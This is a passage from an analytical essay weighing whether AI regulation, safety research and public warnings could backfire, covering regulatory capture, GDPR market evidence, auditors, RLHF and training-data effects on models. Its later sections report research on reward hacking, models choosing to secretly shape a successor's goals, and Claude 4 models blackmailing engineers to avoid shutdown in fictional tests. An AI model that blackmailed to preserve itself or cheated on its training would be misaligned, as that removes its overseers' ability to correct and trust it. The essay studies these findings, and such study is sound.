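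Another reply was that campaigners rarely get to choose between a bad policy and no policy. Germany's early investment in solar research greatly benefited the climate, and its supporters did not have to back the country's restrictions on nuclear power, which would probably have come anyway. Someone who campaigns for a well-designed AI rule is likewise competing with lobbyists who want bad ones. Tabarrok accepted this but argued that even careful campaigners spread a fear of AI that others can use to support worse policies.

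David Mathers objected that governments can treat commercial and military AI differently. They can leave private companies alone and still spend heavily on military AI, so he argued that the danger of military AI is not a reason to oppose rules for companies. He added that military AI depends on commercial research, so slowing down the companies would slow down military AI too.

In the discussion on LessWrong, Tabarrok also argued that companies take more account of the future than governments do, because their prospects affect what they are worth today. A farmer about to retire has a reason to look after the soil, since ruining it would lower the price of the farm. The example works because the farmer bears the loss. If an AI company causes a catastrophe, its owners can lose no more than they invested, and everyone else bears the rest. Companies may therefore plan further ahead than politicians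 and still take far too much risk.

### Rules that are harder to capture

Many people who want AI regulation expect some of it to go wrong. Daniel Kokotajlo, replying to Tabarrok, said they support it because they think the world is in even greater danger without it. The AI researcher Richard Ngo distrusts that argument, much as Hirschman did. If someone believes disaster is almost certain, Ngo reasoned, their best hope is that they are wrong, so they should avoid drastic actions that could make things worse. He thought the regulation favoured by the most worried people had a significant chance of leading to totalitarian rule, or of putting AI in the hands of governments worse than companies at controlling it.

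Kokotajlo replied that the same logic would rule out operating on a patient who will probably die without surgery. But surgeons know roughly how often an operation works, and nobody has a similar record for strict AI laws. So the comparison supports strict rules only for someone who already has reason to think they would help.

Kokotajlo's reply was more useful on which rules are hardest for companies to turn to their own advantage. Economists call it *regulatory capture* when the companies an agency regulates gain control over what it does. Kokotajlo considered this the most likely result of AI regulation in general. He thought the risk was high for rules based on testing models and fixing the problems found, because these could slow down everyone except the biggest companies. He preferred requiring companies to tell the public what their most advanced internal systems can do and why they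 believe those systems are safe. He also saw some advantage in a complete pause, because a simple rule is harder to corrupt than a complicated one.

A disclosure duty gives officials few favors to trade, because they do not decide who may build what. Capture is still possible, since the agency decides which companies must report and how much detail is enough, and companies will lobby over both.

### Powers used for another purpose

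An agency can also misuse its powers without help from companies, as the one in 1a3orn's story does when it favours defence projects. The clearest recent example of a government using an old power in a new way came in June 2026, when the American government restricted two Anthropic models by ordering the company to keep foreign nationals from using them. The order did not involve an AI safety law. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it temporarily withdrew the models from everyone, according to Fast Company Middle East.

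Critics can use this episode as evidence that officials will stretch whatever powers they have. But officials did this without a safety law, so critics have to identify the extra power that such a law would give officials. A licensing law that let an agency refuse any training run would add a lot of power, much more than a law that only required companies to report incidents. Even so, incident reports might help the armed forces decide which models they wanted.

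Legislators can limit this danger by writing published standards and a right of appeal into the law, requiring the agency to give reasons for its decisions, and making its powers expire unless they renew them. But each of these safeguards makes it harder for the agency to act quickly in a real emergency.

### Whether rules entrench large firms

The International Center for Law & Economics, which is sceptical of new AI rules, argues that the fixed costs of legal review and documentation keep small firms out of a market. For example, a compliance cost of $2 million a year for every company is trivial for one with $10 billion in revenue but ruinous for one with $5 million.

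The best evidence comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018. Websites use outside vendors for services such as advertising and visitor statistics, and many of these vendors collect personal data. *Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2020) tracked the vendors of more than 27,000 leading websites. In the week after enforcement began, websites cut the number of vendors they used for EU residents by 15 per cent. They were more likely to drop small vendors, and concentration in the vendor market rose by 17 per cent.

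*Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), the published version of the study, reports that the market-wide changes had disappeared by the end of 2018, though they persisted among advertising vendors, which regulators were watching most closely. The 17 per cent figure covers only the first week, so a critic who quotes it alone leaves out the later decline.

Two studies that covered longer periods give critics more support. *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data* followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months and found that most vendors lost market share while Google gained a lot. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation on Online Usage Behavior* (2024) used data from 6,387 websites to estimate that the law had reduced weekly visits by about 5 per cent after three months and 10 per cent after 18 months. The losses were concentrated among the smallest sites, but nearly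 a quarter of the websites gained from the law.

Other markets barely changed, or became more competitive. *Before and after GDPR* (2021) measured concentration among companies that track people through mobile apps, on an index that reaches 1 when a single company has the whole market. The index rose from 0.112 in 2017 to 0.115 in 2020, but fell from 0.071 to 0.067 when popular apps were given more weight. *Privacy Policies and Consent Management Platforms* (2024) studied the tools that websites use to ask visitors for permission to collect data. The number in use grew from fewer than 20 before the law to 35 by the end of 2019, and new competitors quickly reduced the leader's share, which had been more than 40 per cent. But the law created most of the demand for these tools, so this market is a better guide to what may happen among companies that test AI than among those that build it.

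A rise in concentration also does not prove that the law harmed privacy. Suppose websites have 100 connections to vendors, 30 of them to Google, and then drop 15 connections to small vendors. Google's share rises from 30 to 35 per cent, although it receives data from no more websites than before and fewer companies receive data overall. *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026), a review of research on web tracking, reports that websites embedded fewer trackers after the law took effect. On this evidence, the law reduced some tracking and probably strengthened Google in advertising. Google's stronger position looks like at most a partial offset to the privacy gain, though people who care about competition would count it as a separate harm.

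*Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), a systematic review, reports that companies specialising in pervasive tracking, such as Facebook and Google, gained the most, while smaller businesses found it harder to compete. It also suggests that closer scrutiny could push small businesses to compete on privacy.

### What privacy law can tell us about AI

The GDPR applies to companies of almost every size, whereas many AI safety laws cover only developers that spend enormous sums on training. For a company spending $100 million on one training run, $2 million of compliance work adds 2 per cent to the bill. That much paperwork is unlikely to decide who can compete at the frontier, because the cost of chips already excludes nearly everyone. A licence that officials can refuse is a much greater threat to new competitors than a reporting duty, even if compliance costs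 the same.

But the privacy studies suggest another way rules could entrench large AI developers. Johnson and colleagues found that websites facing larger penalties dropped more vendors. A hospital software company that faces fines when its product fails may similarly choose a well-documented model from a famous developer over an equally good one from a newcomer. A rule for specialists could then strengthen the largest general developers even though it doesn't apply to them. In Laufer and colleagues' model, such a rule can also let a general developer do less for safety.

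Entrenchment could make AI either safer or more dangerous. A government could inspect three developers more easily than thirty, and three could more easily agree to slow down. But those three would have more political influence and more power over everyone else. A critic who has shown that a rule protects large companies still has to say whether the benefits outweigh the dangers.

### The EU AI Act so far

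The EU's AI Act sets requirements for both the developers of general-purpose AI models and the companies that build on them, so it avoids the mistake that Laufer and colleagues warn about. We can't tell from their model, however, whether the Act's requirements are strict enough. Much of the Act is too new to judge, and some of it has not taken effect. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028.

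Until those duties begin, they can hardly have prevented any accidents, and they can have caused only the costs of preparing for them. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* argues that an aggressive campaign has portrayed AI regulation as an enemy of innovation, and that this is discouraging regulators in the EU. The institute campaigns for tighter control of AI companies, but if it is right, predictions that a law will backfire can weaken the law before anyone can test them.

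Two cases from 2024 are weak evidence about the AI Act's effects, although people sometimes blame it when AI products reach Europe late or not at all. In June 2024 Apple said it would hold back its new AI features from the EU, but it blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. The features reached European iPhones the next spring. In July 2024 Meta withheld a new model and complained of unpredictable regulation, though its main dispute was about using Europeans' personal data for training. Withholding these products was a loss for European customers, but it would count towards a backfire on safety only if the products would have made people safer.

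The Act's rules on reporting serious incidents provide a more direct test. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* says OpenAI did not report an incident in May 2026 involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software. OpenAI also has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about a breach of an Australian government health website in June. LawAI thinks this may be partly because it is unclear which incidents the law covers, and wants regulators to interpret the law more broadly and give companies better reasons to report voluntarily.

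Unreported incidents are evidence that the reporting duty achieves less than its supporters hoped, but not that it has backfired, because the public would have known no more about them without the law. To backfire, the law would have to lead companies to search for fewer incidents or stop disclosing some that they used to make public. A rise in the share of incidents that outsiders find first would be a warning sign.

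### Who pays the auditor

Many proposals rely on independent auditors to check what companies report. Tsoy's model assumes that these audits work. But companies often choose and pay their own auditors, who may lose the next contract if they find too many faults. Under the EU AI Act, most developers of high-risk systems will check their own compliance, and some will have to hire an approved outside body, which they can choose.

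Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, found that the auditors regularly reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was really higher. For some factories, the researchers experimented by assigning auditors at random, paying them from a central fund and having other people check their measurements. Those auditors reported much more honestly, and the factories they audited then polluted less.

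AI is harder to audit than smoke because there is no agreed way to measure whether a model is safe. Even an honest auditor could therefore miss a serious danger, and a dishonest one would be hard to catch. But the payment problem can be solved the same way, by having a regulator collect a fee from every large developer and assign the auditors itself.

A bad audit can do more harm than no audit if people trust it. Suppose one model in ten is dangerous, and auditors who want to keep their clients pass 95 per cent of dangerous models and 99 per cent of safe ones. A model that passes still has a 9.6 per cent chance of being dangerous, barely lower than the 10 per cent chance it had before the audit. If officials take the pass as proof of safety and stop making their own checks, more dangerous models will reach the public than if the law had never required an audit.

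## Whether safety research and public warnings can raise the risk

A bad audit does harm by persuading officials that somebody has checked a model. Critics say safety research can do the same harm even where no law exists. *Quotes*, a collection of recent remarks about backfire, includes an October 2025 interview with Holden Karnofsky, who has funded and worked on AI safety for years. He said *alignment research*, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, might draw people away from an approach that would have worked, or give them "a false sense of security" so that they move on to other things. He chose this example because it sounds so harmless, and thought one could find similar dangers in any project.

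Four arguments of this kind are specific enough to examine: that safety research speeds up AI development by making AI more useful, that it removes obstacles to releasing AI too early, that public warnings prompt people to start AI companies and provoke opposition, and that text about dangerous AI leads models trained on it to behave dangerously.

### Safety research that makes AI more useful

The usual example is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare pairs of a model's answers and pick the better one. A second model learns from these choices to predict which answers people will like, and the developer trains the first model to give answers that the second scores highly. Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind described the method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). Several of them worked on safety, and they wanted a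 way to teach goals that people can recognise but cannot easily write as a formula.

The method also proved very valuable commercially. In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a model trained this way to answers from GPT-3, a model more than 100 times as large. That November OpenAI released ChatGPT, also trained with RLHF, and a rush of investment in AI followed.

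For this to count as backfire, the safety researchers must have brought dangerous AI forward, and the lost time must matter more than whatever the method did for safety. ChatGPT would probably have arrived later without them, but perhaps not much later. Companies had an obvious commercial reason to make models follow instructions, and by 2021 researchers at Google had partly done this by training a model on ordinary tasks phrased as instructions. If the safety researchers brought the boom forward by a year, and the extra money made AI progress 25 per cent faster during that year, dangerous AI would arrive about three months sooner. That is a real harm, but much smaller than people imagine when they hear that safety researchers started the AI boom.

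The same reasoning reduces the credit the researchers deserve. If somebody else would have invented RLHF a year later, they can claim only one year of better-behaved chatbots. Critics who count the whole boom as harm and defenders who count every improvement since 2022 as benefit both ignore what would have happened without the research.

Christiano has defended the work on different grounds. *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (Wei Dai, 2025) summarises his argument that some harder alignment problems may be out of reach until people have learned to align today's models, so RLHF built up knowledge and skills that researchers will need later. In the example, RLHF did more good than harm if what researchers learned from it saves more than three months of work on the harder problems. Nobody has measured the time saved, and people who doubt that similar methods will solve the harder problems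 will put it near zero.

### Solving the problems that leaders can see

Wei Dai, who has written about AI risk for many years, has a more general objection. He calls a safety problem *legible* if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough that they probably won't release an AI, or allow its release, until the problem is solved. An *illegible* problem is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, so leaders may well go ahead without a solution. He acknowledges that legibility is a matter of degree. He argues that solving a legible problem removes a reason to wait, so the AI comes out sooner and researchers have less time for the illegible problems. He concludes that work on highly legible problems has little value and may do harm, while making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it.

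The idea came to him as he wondered why he felt bad that Joe Carlsmith, the philosopher whose six premises appeared earlier, was joining Anthropic to work on alignment. He had often said he wanted more philosophers in the field, but he realised that he wanted them to work on illegible problems. His examples in *Problems I've tried to legibilize* include the dangers that AI systems able to coordinate very well will concentrate power, and that AI which is bad at philosophy will make disastrous mistakes when it helps with safety research.

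To illustrate the argument, suppose an AI has one visible problem and one hidden problem. If nobody solves them, the visible problem has a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and the hidden problem has a 30 per cent chance. Safety research would solve the visible problem in three years instead of six. Separately, the chance that somebody has solved the hidden problem rises by 10 percentage points a year.

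| | Risk without the research | Risk with the research |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders wait until the visible problem is solved | 12% | 21% |
| Leaders release the AI after three years regardless | 37% | 21% |

If leaders wait, the research backfires because it takes away three years of work on the hidden problem. If they do not wait, the research removes a danger and delays nothing. On these figures, it does harm in expectation only if the chance that leaders would wait is more than about 64 per cent.

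One reader of Wei Dai's post called this the "halt assumption" and doubted it, because unsolved problems were already plain to see and nobody was halting. About a week after xAI's chatbot Grok began calling itself MechaHitler, the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the company. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 are better evidence for Wei Dai, since the company did stop training over visible problems, but neither pause lasted more than about two weeks. If leaders will wait only days or weeks for a solution, finding one sooner brings the danger forward by no more than that.

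Another reader was suspicious of any argument that we should not make something better because other people will respond badly. Wei Dai replied that the case against speeding up AI has the same form, since a more capable AI also does harm only if somebody releases it too early or fails to secure it. This is a fair answer to anyone who rejects all strategic arguments, but it doesn't show that the original argument is right. Whether it is right depends on how long leaders would wait and how much progress others would make on the hidden problems in the meantime.

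One worry is that solving visible problems can make hidden ones worse, and the main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People reward answers that look good to them, so the training may teach a model to hide its faults as well as avoid them. An evaluator could test this by planting faults that raters are likely to miss and checking whether those faults become more common after training. If they do, RLHF does harm even if it doesn't speed up the model's release.

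### Whether only careful companies adopt safety methods

Some people who want stronger laws argue that safety research by itself puts careful companies at a disadvantage. Without a law, they say, only careful companies adopt the new safeguards, which slow them down. Reckless companies release models sooner, attract more investment and use their better models to speed up their own research, so the most dangerous company ends up ahead.

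This is displacement again, caused by a voluntary safeguard instead of a law. As with a strict law, a safeguard that makes the careful company much safer backfires only if it also greatly reduces that company's chance of winning. Anthropic's success is some evidence that ordinary safety work reduces that chance far less.

This argument also conflicts with the complaint that RLHF sped up AI. A critic can make either charge against safety research as a whole, but will struggle to make both against the same method. If a method makes AI more useful, reckless companies will adopt it too, so it won't put careful ones at a disadvantage. If it only slows its users down, only careful companies will use it, so it won't speed up AI in general.

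### The founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic

People who warned about AI helped create the companies that are now building it. Shane Legg, who founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman in 2010, already thought that advanced AI might threaten human survival. He and Hassabis met Peter Thiel, one of their first investors, through a conference run by the Singularity Institute. Yudkowsky had co-founded the institute to speed up the development of AI, but it had since turned to AI's dangers. Google bought DeepMind in 2014. The following year Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that nobody could stop people from developing AI, and that it would be good if someone other than Google got there first. They and others founded OpenAI that December. In 2021 Dario Amodei and several colleagues, who wanted to put more weight on safety, left OpenAI and founded Anthropic.

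Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up the arrival of human-level AI, by getting people interested in it, helping DeepMind get funding and influencing the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was probably teasing a critic, but he helped found OpenAI, and his email to Musk is good evidence that fear of one AI company was a motive for starting another.

It is much harder to say what would have happened without the warnings. Many of the crucial advances came from people with other motives. Google researchers, for example, invented the *transformer*, the design behind today's language models, while working on translation. We can imagine at least two alternative histories that fit what actually happened. In one, DeepMind never finds its first investor, and Google builds similar models a few years later with no competitor that employs a large safety team. If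 so, the warnings may have done good by putting more careful people in charge. In the other, Google sees no reason to hurry and the world gets ten more years to prepare, which would mean the warnings did a great deal of harm.

The founders' fears are also weaker evidence than they seem, because someone who thinks AI will become enormously powerful has a reason both to worry about it and to build it. We would therefore expect many founders of ambitious AI companies to talk about danger even if the warnings had made little difference to them. Suppose we start with a 30 per cent chance that the warnings sped AI up by several years. If the founders were 90 per cent likely to talk about safety in that case and 60 per cent likely otherwise, learning that they did talk about it raises the chance only to 39 per cent.

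A critic who cites these companies has also picked the most famous people the warnings reached. A fair count would include those who read the same warnings and became safety researchers, went into government or decided not to work on AI. It would also include the companies' own safety work, some of which would not otherwise exist. Even then, we would have only one history to study, and its three companies are closer to one case than to three because they were partly reactions to each other.

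### Whether advocacy has polarised opinion

Warnings can also create enemies. Karnofsky thinks this happens more easily in AI than in global health, because whatever someone tries to do about AI, "there's some coalition that's trying to do the exact opposite."

In *The Flood*, Anton Leicht, who writes about AI politics, describes how money can have this effect. When a few groups do most of the spending on AI safety, their opponents have an obvious target, which helps them raise money. His example is the 2026 Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district. Public First, a network that supports AI safety, spent heavily to elect Alex Bores, and an industry-backed group called Leading the Future spent heavily to stop him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher. Leicht says such fights have led congressional leaders to encourage members not to take a stand on AI.

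The result of the race is weak evidence, because Leicht says Lasher had been the presumptive nominee from the start. He may be right about frightened politicians, but he doesn't say how many there are, and he admits to some bias. He liked a draft federal bill that would have combined safety rules with limits on state AI laws, and a group connected to Public First ran advertisements against one of the bill's sponsors. He wants safety donors to keep spending, but to fund many different groups, so that politicians from both parties can support AI safety in their own terms.

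If warnings had polarised the public, the gap between the parties should have widened as the warnings spread. Instead, it nearly closed while concern rose. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans who said the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited was 37 per cent in 2021, 38 per cent in 2022, 52 per cent in 2023 and 50 per cent in 2025. Republicans used to be more concerned than Democrats, but by 2025 the two were almost level, at 50 and 51 per cent.

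These surveys don't show whether the warnings caused the rise. ChatGPT came out about two weeks before the 2022 survey, so it was spreading while the best-known warnings were appearing. The question is also about daily life, and people who agree that AI is worrying may disagree about extinction or what the government should do. The last of these surveys came before the expensive campaigns of 2026.

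Experiments can separate the effect of a message from the effects of other events in the same year. In *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed people different kinds of news about AI in three experiments with more than 10,000 participants. Reading about catastrophic risks made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. This is good evidence against the common argument that warnings about extinction backfire by distracting people from present harms. The experiments didn't test whether the same warnings widen the divide between political parties.

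In an experiment reported in *Party Over Policy* (2003), the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen described generous and strict welfare plans to students and told some of them which party supported each plan. Those who were told followed their party even when its plan was the kind they would normally oppose. If the same is true of AI, the news that one party has adopted an argument about danger is more likely to divide people than the argument itself. Some of the strictest American proposals, including Sanders's ban and Jayapal's federal charters, now come from the left. Supporters who want to avoid polarisation should therefore watch whether the gap in Pew's survey opens again, and worry more about who sponsors their bills than about how often they mention catastrophe.

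### Whether text about dangerous AI makes AI dangerous

The last argument is that people who warn about evil AI could help to create it. Language models learn from enormous amounts of text, much of it about AI systems that lie, seize power and kill people. A model that learns from this text what AIs are supposed to be like may then act that way. Alex Turner (2025) called this "dark irony" in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI*. Stories like this are easy to write, but Turner also listed the experiments that would show whether it was true. He proposed building a set of test questions, measuring existing models, and comparing remedies first at a small scale and then at a large one.

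Researchers can test how text affects a model by training it again with different text, but they have no such test for how the warnings affected the history of OpenAI. In 2025, Hu, Wright and colleagues reported an early result from Anthropic in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. They trained models on documents that discussed *reward hacking* (getting a high score in training by cheating) but didn't demonstrate it. The models then cheated more or less often, depending on the documents.

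The most careful test is in *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), which compares four models trained on different text about AI. Each has 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and was trained on about 550 billion *tokens*, or pieces of words. One model was trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text with most of the material about AI removed. The remaining two were trained on ordinary web text plus extra documents, about 1 per cent of the total, which described AI systems in dangerous situations, misbehaving in one model's documents and behaving well in the other's.

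Each model then answered thousands of questions in which an AI must choose between a good action and a tempting bad one, such as secretly designing its successor to share its own goals. Some questions described the same situations as the extra documents, and others came from a safety textbook that wasn't used to write those documents. Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same *post-training*, the later stage that turns a model into a useful assistant, and repeated the test.

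| What the model had read about AI | Bad choices before post-training | Bad choices before post-training, textbook questions | Bad choices after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 35% |
| Very little | 31% | 22% | 31% |
| Ordinary text plus misbehaving AI | 51% | 40% | 27% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% | 13% |

The first two rows are the best evidence for the backfire argument. Reading what people ordinarily write about AI raised the rate of bad choices by 14 percentage points before post-training, but by only 4 points afterwards. Once post-trained, the model that had read extra stories of misbehaviour behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model with a clear idea of bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it. But the effect depends heavily on when and how a model reads such text. When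 they added the documents about misbehaviour only near the end of the first stage of training, the rate was about 67 per cent before post-training and still 45 per cent afterwards.

The effect may also return. According to the forum summary of *Alignment Pretraining*, further training on harmless material partly reversed the effects of post-training, and the models moved back towards their earlier rates.

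The experiment still does not show that safety warnings caused the 14-point difference. Tice and colleagues removed almost every kind of document about AI, including news and science fiction, and flagged 9.3 per cent of the first-stage training documents. Warnings from safety researchers are presumably a small part of that. If they were 1 per cent of the flagged documents, and every document mattered equally, they would account for about 0.14 of the 14 points. Some documents clearly matter more than others, so the true figure could be much higher. Researchers could measure it by removing only the warnings. Tice and colleagues also trained each model only once, so chance differences between training runs may explain some of the smaller gaps.

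### Whether the effect survives in larger models

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) repeated part of the experiment on a model the size of o4-mini, one of the company's earlier reasoning models. One copy was trained on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AI, another on 230,000 about misbehaving AI, and a third on neither. All three were then trained to reason about mathematics and code, without safety training, which could have hidden differences between them.

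On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the copies ranked in the expected order, but with smaller gaps. The pattern mostly disappeared on tests that looked less like the documents. In conversation, the copy that had read about misbehaving AI did about as well on most tests as the one that had read about good AI. It did worse on a test of blackmail and better on a test of concern for people's long-term welfare. When the models carried out tasks as agents, they showed no significant difference on average. OpenAI has an interest in finding that its training data is safe, but it also had a reason to hope that the easy remedy would work, and it reported that the remedy did not.

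Anthropic reached a more worrying conclusion about its own Claude 4 models, which had sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) concludes that later training had mostly failed to cover such situations, rather than teaching the models to behave this way. The models then fell back on what they had learned from ordinary text about how an AI behaves in a dramatic story. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training on documents about Claude's principles and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, and improvements of this kind lasted through further training.

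According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, the company believes Claude's blackmail threats came from internet text that portrays AI as evil. Anthropic is right to call this a belief, because stories that portray AI as good could reduce blackmail whatever had caused it, so their success does not identify the cause. To identify it, Anthropic would have to train a similar model without the evil-AI text and give it the same test.

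Models may pick up bad behavior from stories about humans as readily as from text about AI. *Story Imprinting* (2026) tested whether an assistant would copy the human characters it reads about. In some of the stories, helpful people started talking about bees whenever someone told them not to do something. The trait was deliberately absurd so that the assistant could only have picked it up from the stories. In another case, an assistant trained on such stories gave sensible advice about a faulty circuit breaker, then recommended bypassing the breaker after the user was rude. If models absorb the habits of human characters this easily, they could still learn bad behavior from human villains even if every warning about AI were removed.

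### How easily later training overrides what a model has read

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, trained models of up to about 110 billion parameters to choose crews for fictional trading ships. They trained one model first on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules, and then on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and pursuing profit led to the same choice. In tests where the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. When they changed 164 of the examples to favour profit over the charter, the rate fell to 13 per cent. The model still recited the charter and said that it preferred following rules to making money.

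The reverse also happened. A model that had read about profit-seeking dispatchers chose profit 92 per cent of the time, but only 46 per cent once 2 per cent of its training examples favoured the charter. This is mildly reassuring about warnings, since a little contrary training might also override what a model has learned from stories of evil AI. But a few careless examples later on could also undo the protection developers hope to get from stories of good AI. Choosing crews is very different from blackmail, though, and real companies use much more elaborate training.

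*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) found a similar gap between what models say and what they do. Models that learn to cheat in training can start to misbehave in unrelated ways, perhaps because they associate cheating with being bad. Jose and Stastny tried to break that association by adding documents that presented cheating as acceptable. The models spoke more favourably of cheating, but still became broadly misaligned once they learned to cheat. Telling the models during the training itself that cheating was acceptable did prevent this.

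### What this means for people who write warnings

Before these experiments, people could only argue about whether the story was plausible. It is now fairly clear that text about AI can change how a model behaves, and that the effect can be large before post-training but is often much weaker afterwards and in situations unlike those in the text. The remaining disagreement is about how much of the effect comes from warnings in particular, and how much survives the training that companies give their best models.

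*Consider keeping your threat models private* cites the study by Hu and colleagues as a reason to limit public discussion of AI threats that are very new, far from obvious or especially catastrophic, though it otherwise supports openness. Limiting discussion may be sensible for a few detailed descriptions of new dangers. It would be a bad general rule, because one more article about a familiar danger adds almost nothing to what models have already been trained on, while the people who need to hear about the danger may not have read anything about it.

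Silence would not be the best remedy even if the effect were large. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced bad choices much more than removing nearly everything about AI did, though it lowered average scores on tests of general ability by 2 to 4 percentage points. Many of those documents discuss the danger openly, describing an AI that considers doing something terrible and decides against it. The researchers also tried rewriting old novels to include a kind AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck has a steadfast AI companion, but these helped much less.

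Developers, unlike writers, can choose what their models are trained on. They can leave out particular documents, add better ones, and measure the effect before release, without anyone having to stop warning the public. One reader of Turner's post agreed with his claims but wanted him to say prominently that they were not an argument against discussing the dangers of AI.

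## Deciding when the sign of the effect is uncertain

Holden Karnofsky works on AI safety, but he thinks that even alignment research could do harm. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* (2025), the interviewer Rob Wiblin asked whether people could be 60 per cent confident that a well-defined safety project would help, or only 51 per cent. Karnofsky thought even 51 was too high, and he expects the figure to approach 50 as people learn about more considerations. Uncertainty about whether a policy's total effect is good or bad is called *sign uncertainty*.

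His main reason is that almost any policy will either concentrate power over AI or spread it, and both can be dangerous. He also thinks we may be wrong about what a good future looks like, and that a safety researcher could do net harm just by annoying the wrong person.

Someone who reasons well and is 60 per cent sure that a project will help should expect new evidence to leave that figure unchanged on average, not to pull it towards 50. If they can predict that it will fall to 51, 60 was too high to begin with. Karnofsky more or less accepts this, since he thinks people always overestimate how reliably their actions do good. If hidden considerations do push estimates towards 50 per cent, a critic who is 90 per cent sure that a policy will backfire is overconfident too.

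Karnofsky works on AI anyway because he thinks the stakes are enormous. Suppose a project has a 51 per cent chance of doing a certain amount of good and a 49 per cent chance of doing equal harm. Its expected benefit is 2 per cent of that amount. A project with a 90 per cent chance of doing good and a 10 per cent chance of doing equal harm has an expected benefit of 80 per cent, so the first project needs 40 times the stakes to match it. Karnofsky thinks AI is probably the most important problem to work on, but sign uncertainty is one reason he doesn't think it is several orders of magnitude more important than the others. He has a personal interest in the answer, because he works at Anthropic and his wife is its president.

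A law needs more than a slightly better than even chance of helping, because some of its costs are certain. If a reporting law had a 51 per cent chance of preventing ten accidents and a 49 per cent chance of causing ten, it would prevent 0.2 accidents on average, and the public would pay for the agency that runs it either way.

Wiblin objected that if twice as many people worked on every kind of AI safety, the result would surely be more than 51 per cent likely to be good. Karnofsky agreed, because chance errors shrink in a larger sample. If each project has a 51 per cent chance of helping and the projects are independent and equally important, about 100 of them have a 58 per cent chance of doing good overall, and about 10,000 have a 98 per cent chance. But projects that share a flaw are not independent. If they all concentrate power, and that turns out to be the greater danger, adding more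 projects increases the harm.

### Effects nobody has thought of

Anthony DiGiovanni goes further than Karnofsky. In *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (2025), he argues that we cannot even conceive of many of the futures that matter, and that our intuitions about a plan's total effects don't account for these gaps precisely enough. In *Quotes*, he applies this to AI safety. Even if a project has none of the harms on his list, he doubts that anyone can call it good or bad in expectation without making an arbitrary choice, because we also have to allow for harms and benefits that nobody has discovered.

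In his view, the effects we can name are a small and biased sample of all the effects. Suppose people have thought of ten equally important effects of a law, seven good and three bad. If these were a random sample, we would expect most of the other effects to be good too. But if the law's supporters wrote the list, and they notice good effects three times as readily as bad ones, we would expect only about 44 per cent of all the law's effects to be good. The share falls below half once that ratio exceeds about 2.3, and nobody knows the true ratio. A list written by critics could be biased the other way.

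DiGiovanni thinks the evidence doesn't support any particular number for the chance of doing good, including 50 or 51 per cent.

### When unknown effects cancel out

Many people would reply that we can ignore unknown effects because they are as likely to be good as bad. *Cluelessness* (2016), by the philosopher Hilary Greaves, explains when this reply works.

One of her examples is stopping to help an old lady cross the road. Stopping slightly delays other people, which changes who meets whom and which children they conceive, and what those children do will matter far more than the crossing. These effects will not cancel out in reality. If there were 10,000 of them, each as large as the benefit to the old lady and equally likely to be good or bad, they would typically add up to a net good or harm about 80 times as large as that benefit.

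But the unforeseeable effects do cancel out in expectation. For example, we have no more reason to think that helping the old lady will lead to a murderous dictator in the next century than that walking past her will, so we should decide based on the benefit to her. Greaves calls this *simple cluelessness* and thinks it is harmless.

*Complex cluelessness* is more troubling. It arises when we have specific reasons to think that one choice will have much better unforeseen effects than another, specific reasons to think the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is paying for bed nets, which protect children from malaria. Saving children's lives changes the size of the population, and the good or harm this does could outweigh the nets' direct benefit. Foreign money for health care might also weaken the pressure on governments to provide it. Unlike the stories about dictators,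 these arguments do not come in matching pairs. Greaves points out that inconclusive arguments on both sides do not oblige us to put the probability at 50 per cent.

An AI incident-reporting law produces both kinds of cluelessness. It will change which people meet at the agency's canteen, but we can ignore this because we have no more reason to expect good consequences from it than bad ones. The reports could also lead a later government to stop a dangerous project, or help it identify the model most useful to its army. We have some reason to expect each of these effects, and the reasons differ, so we can't assume the effects cancel out.

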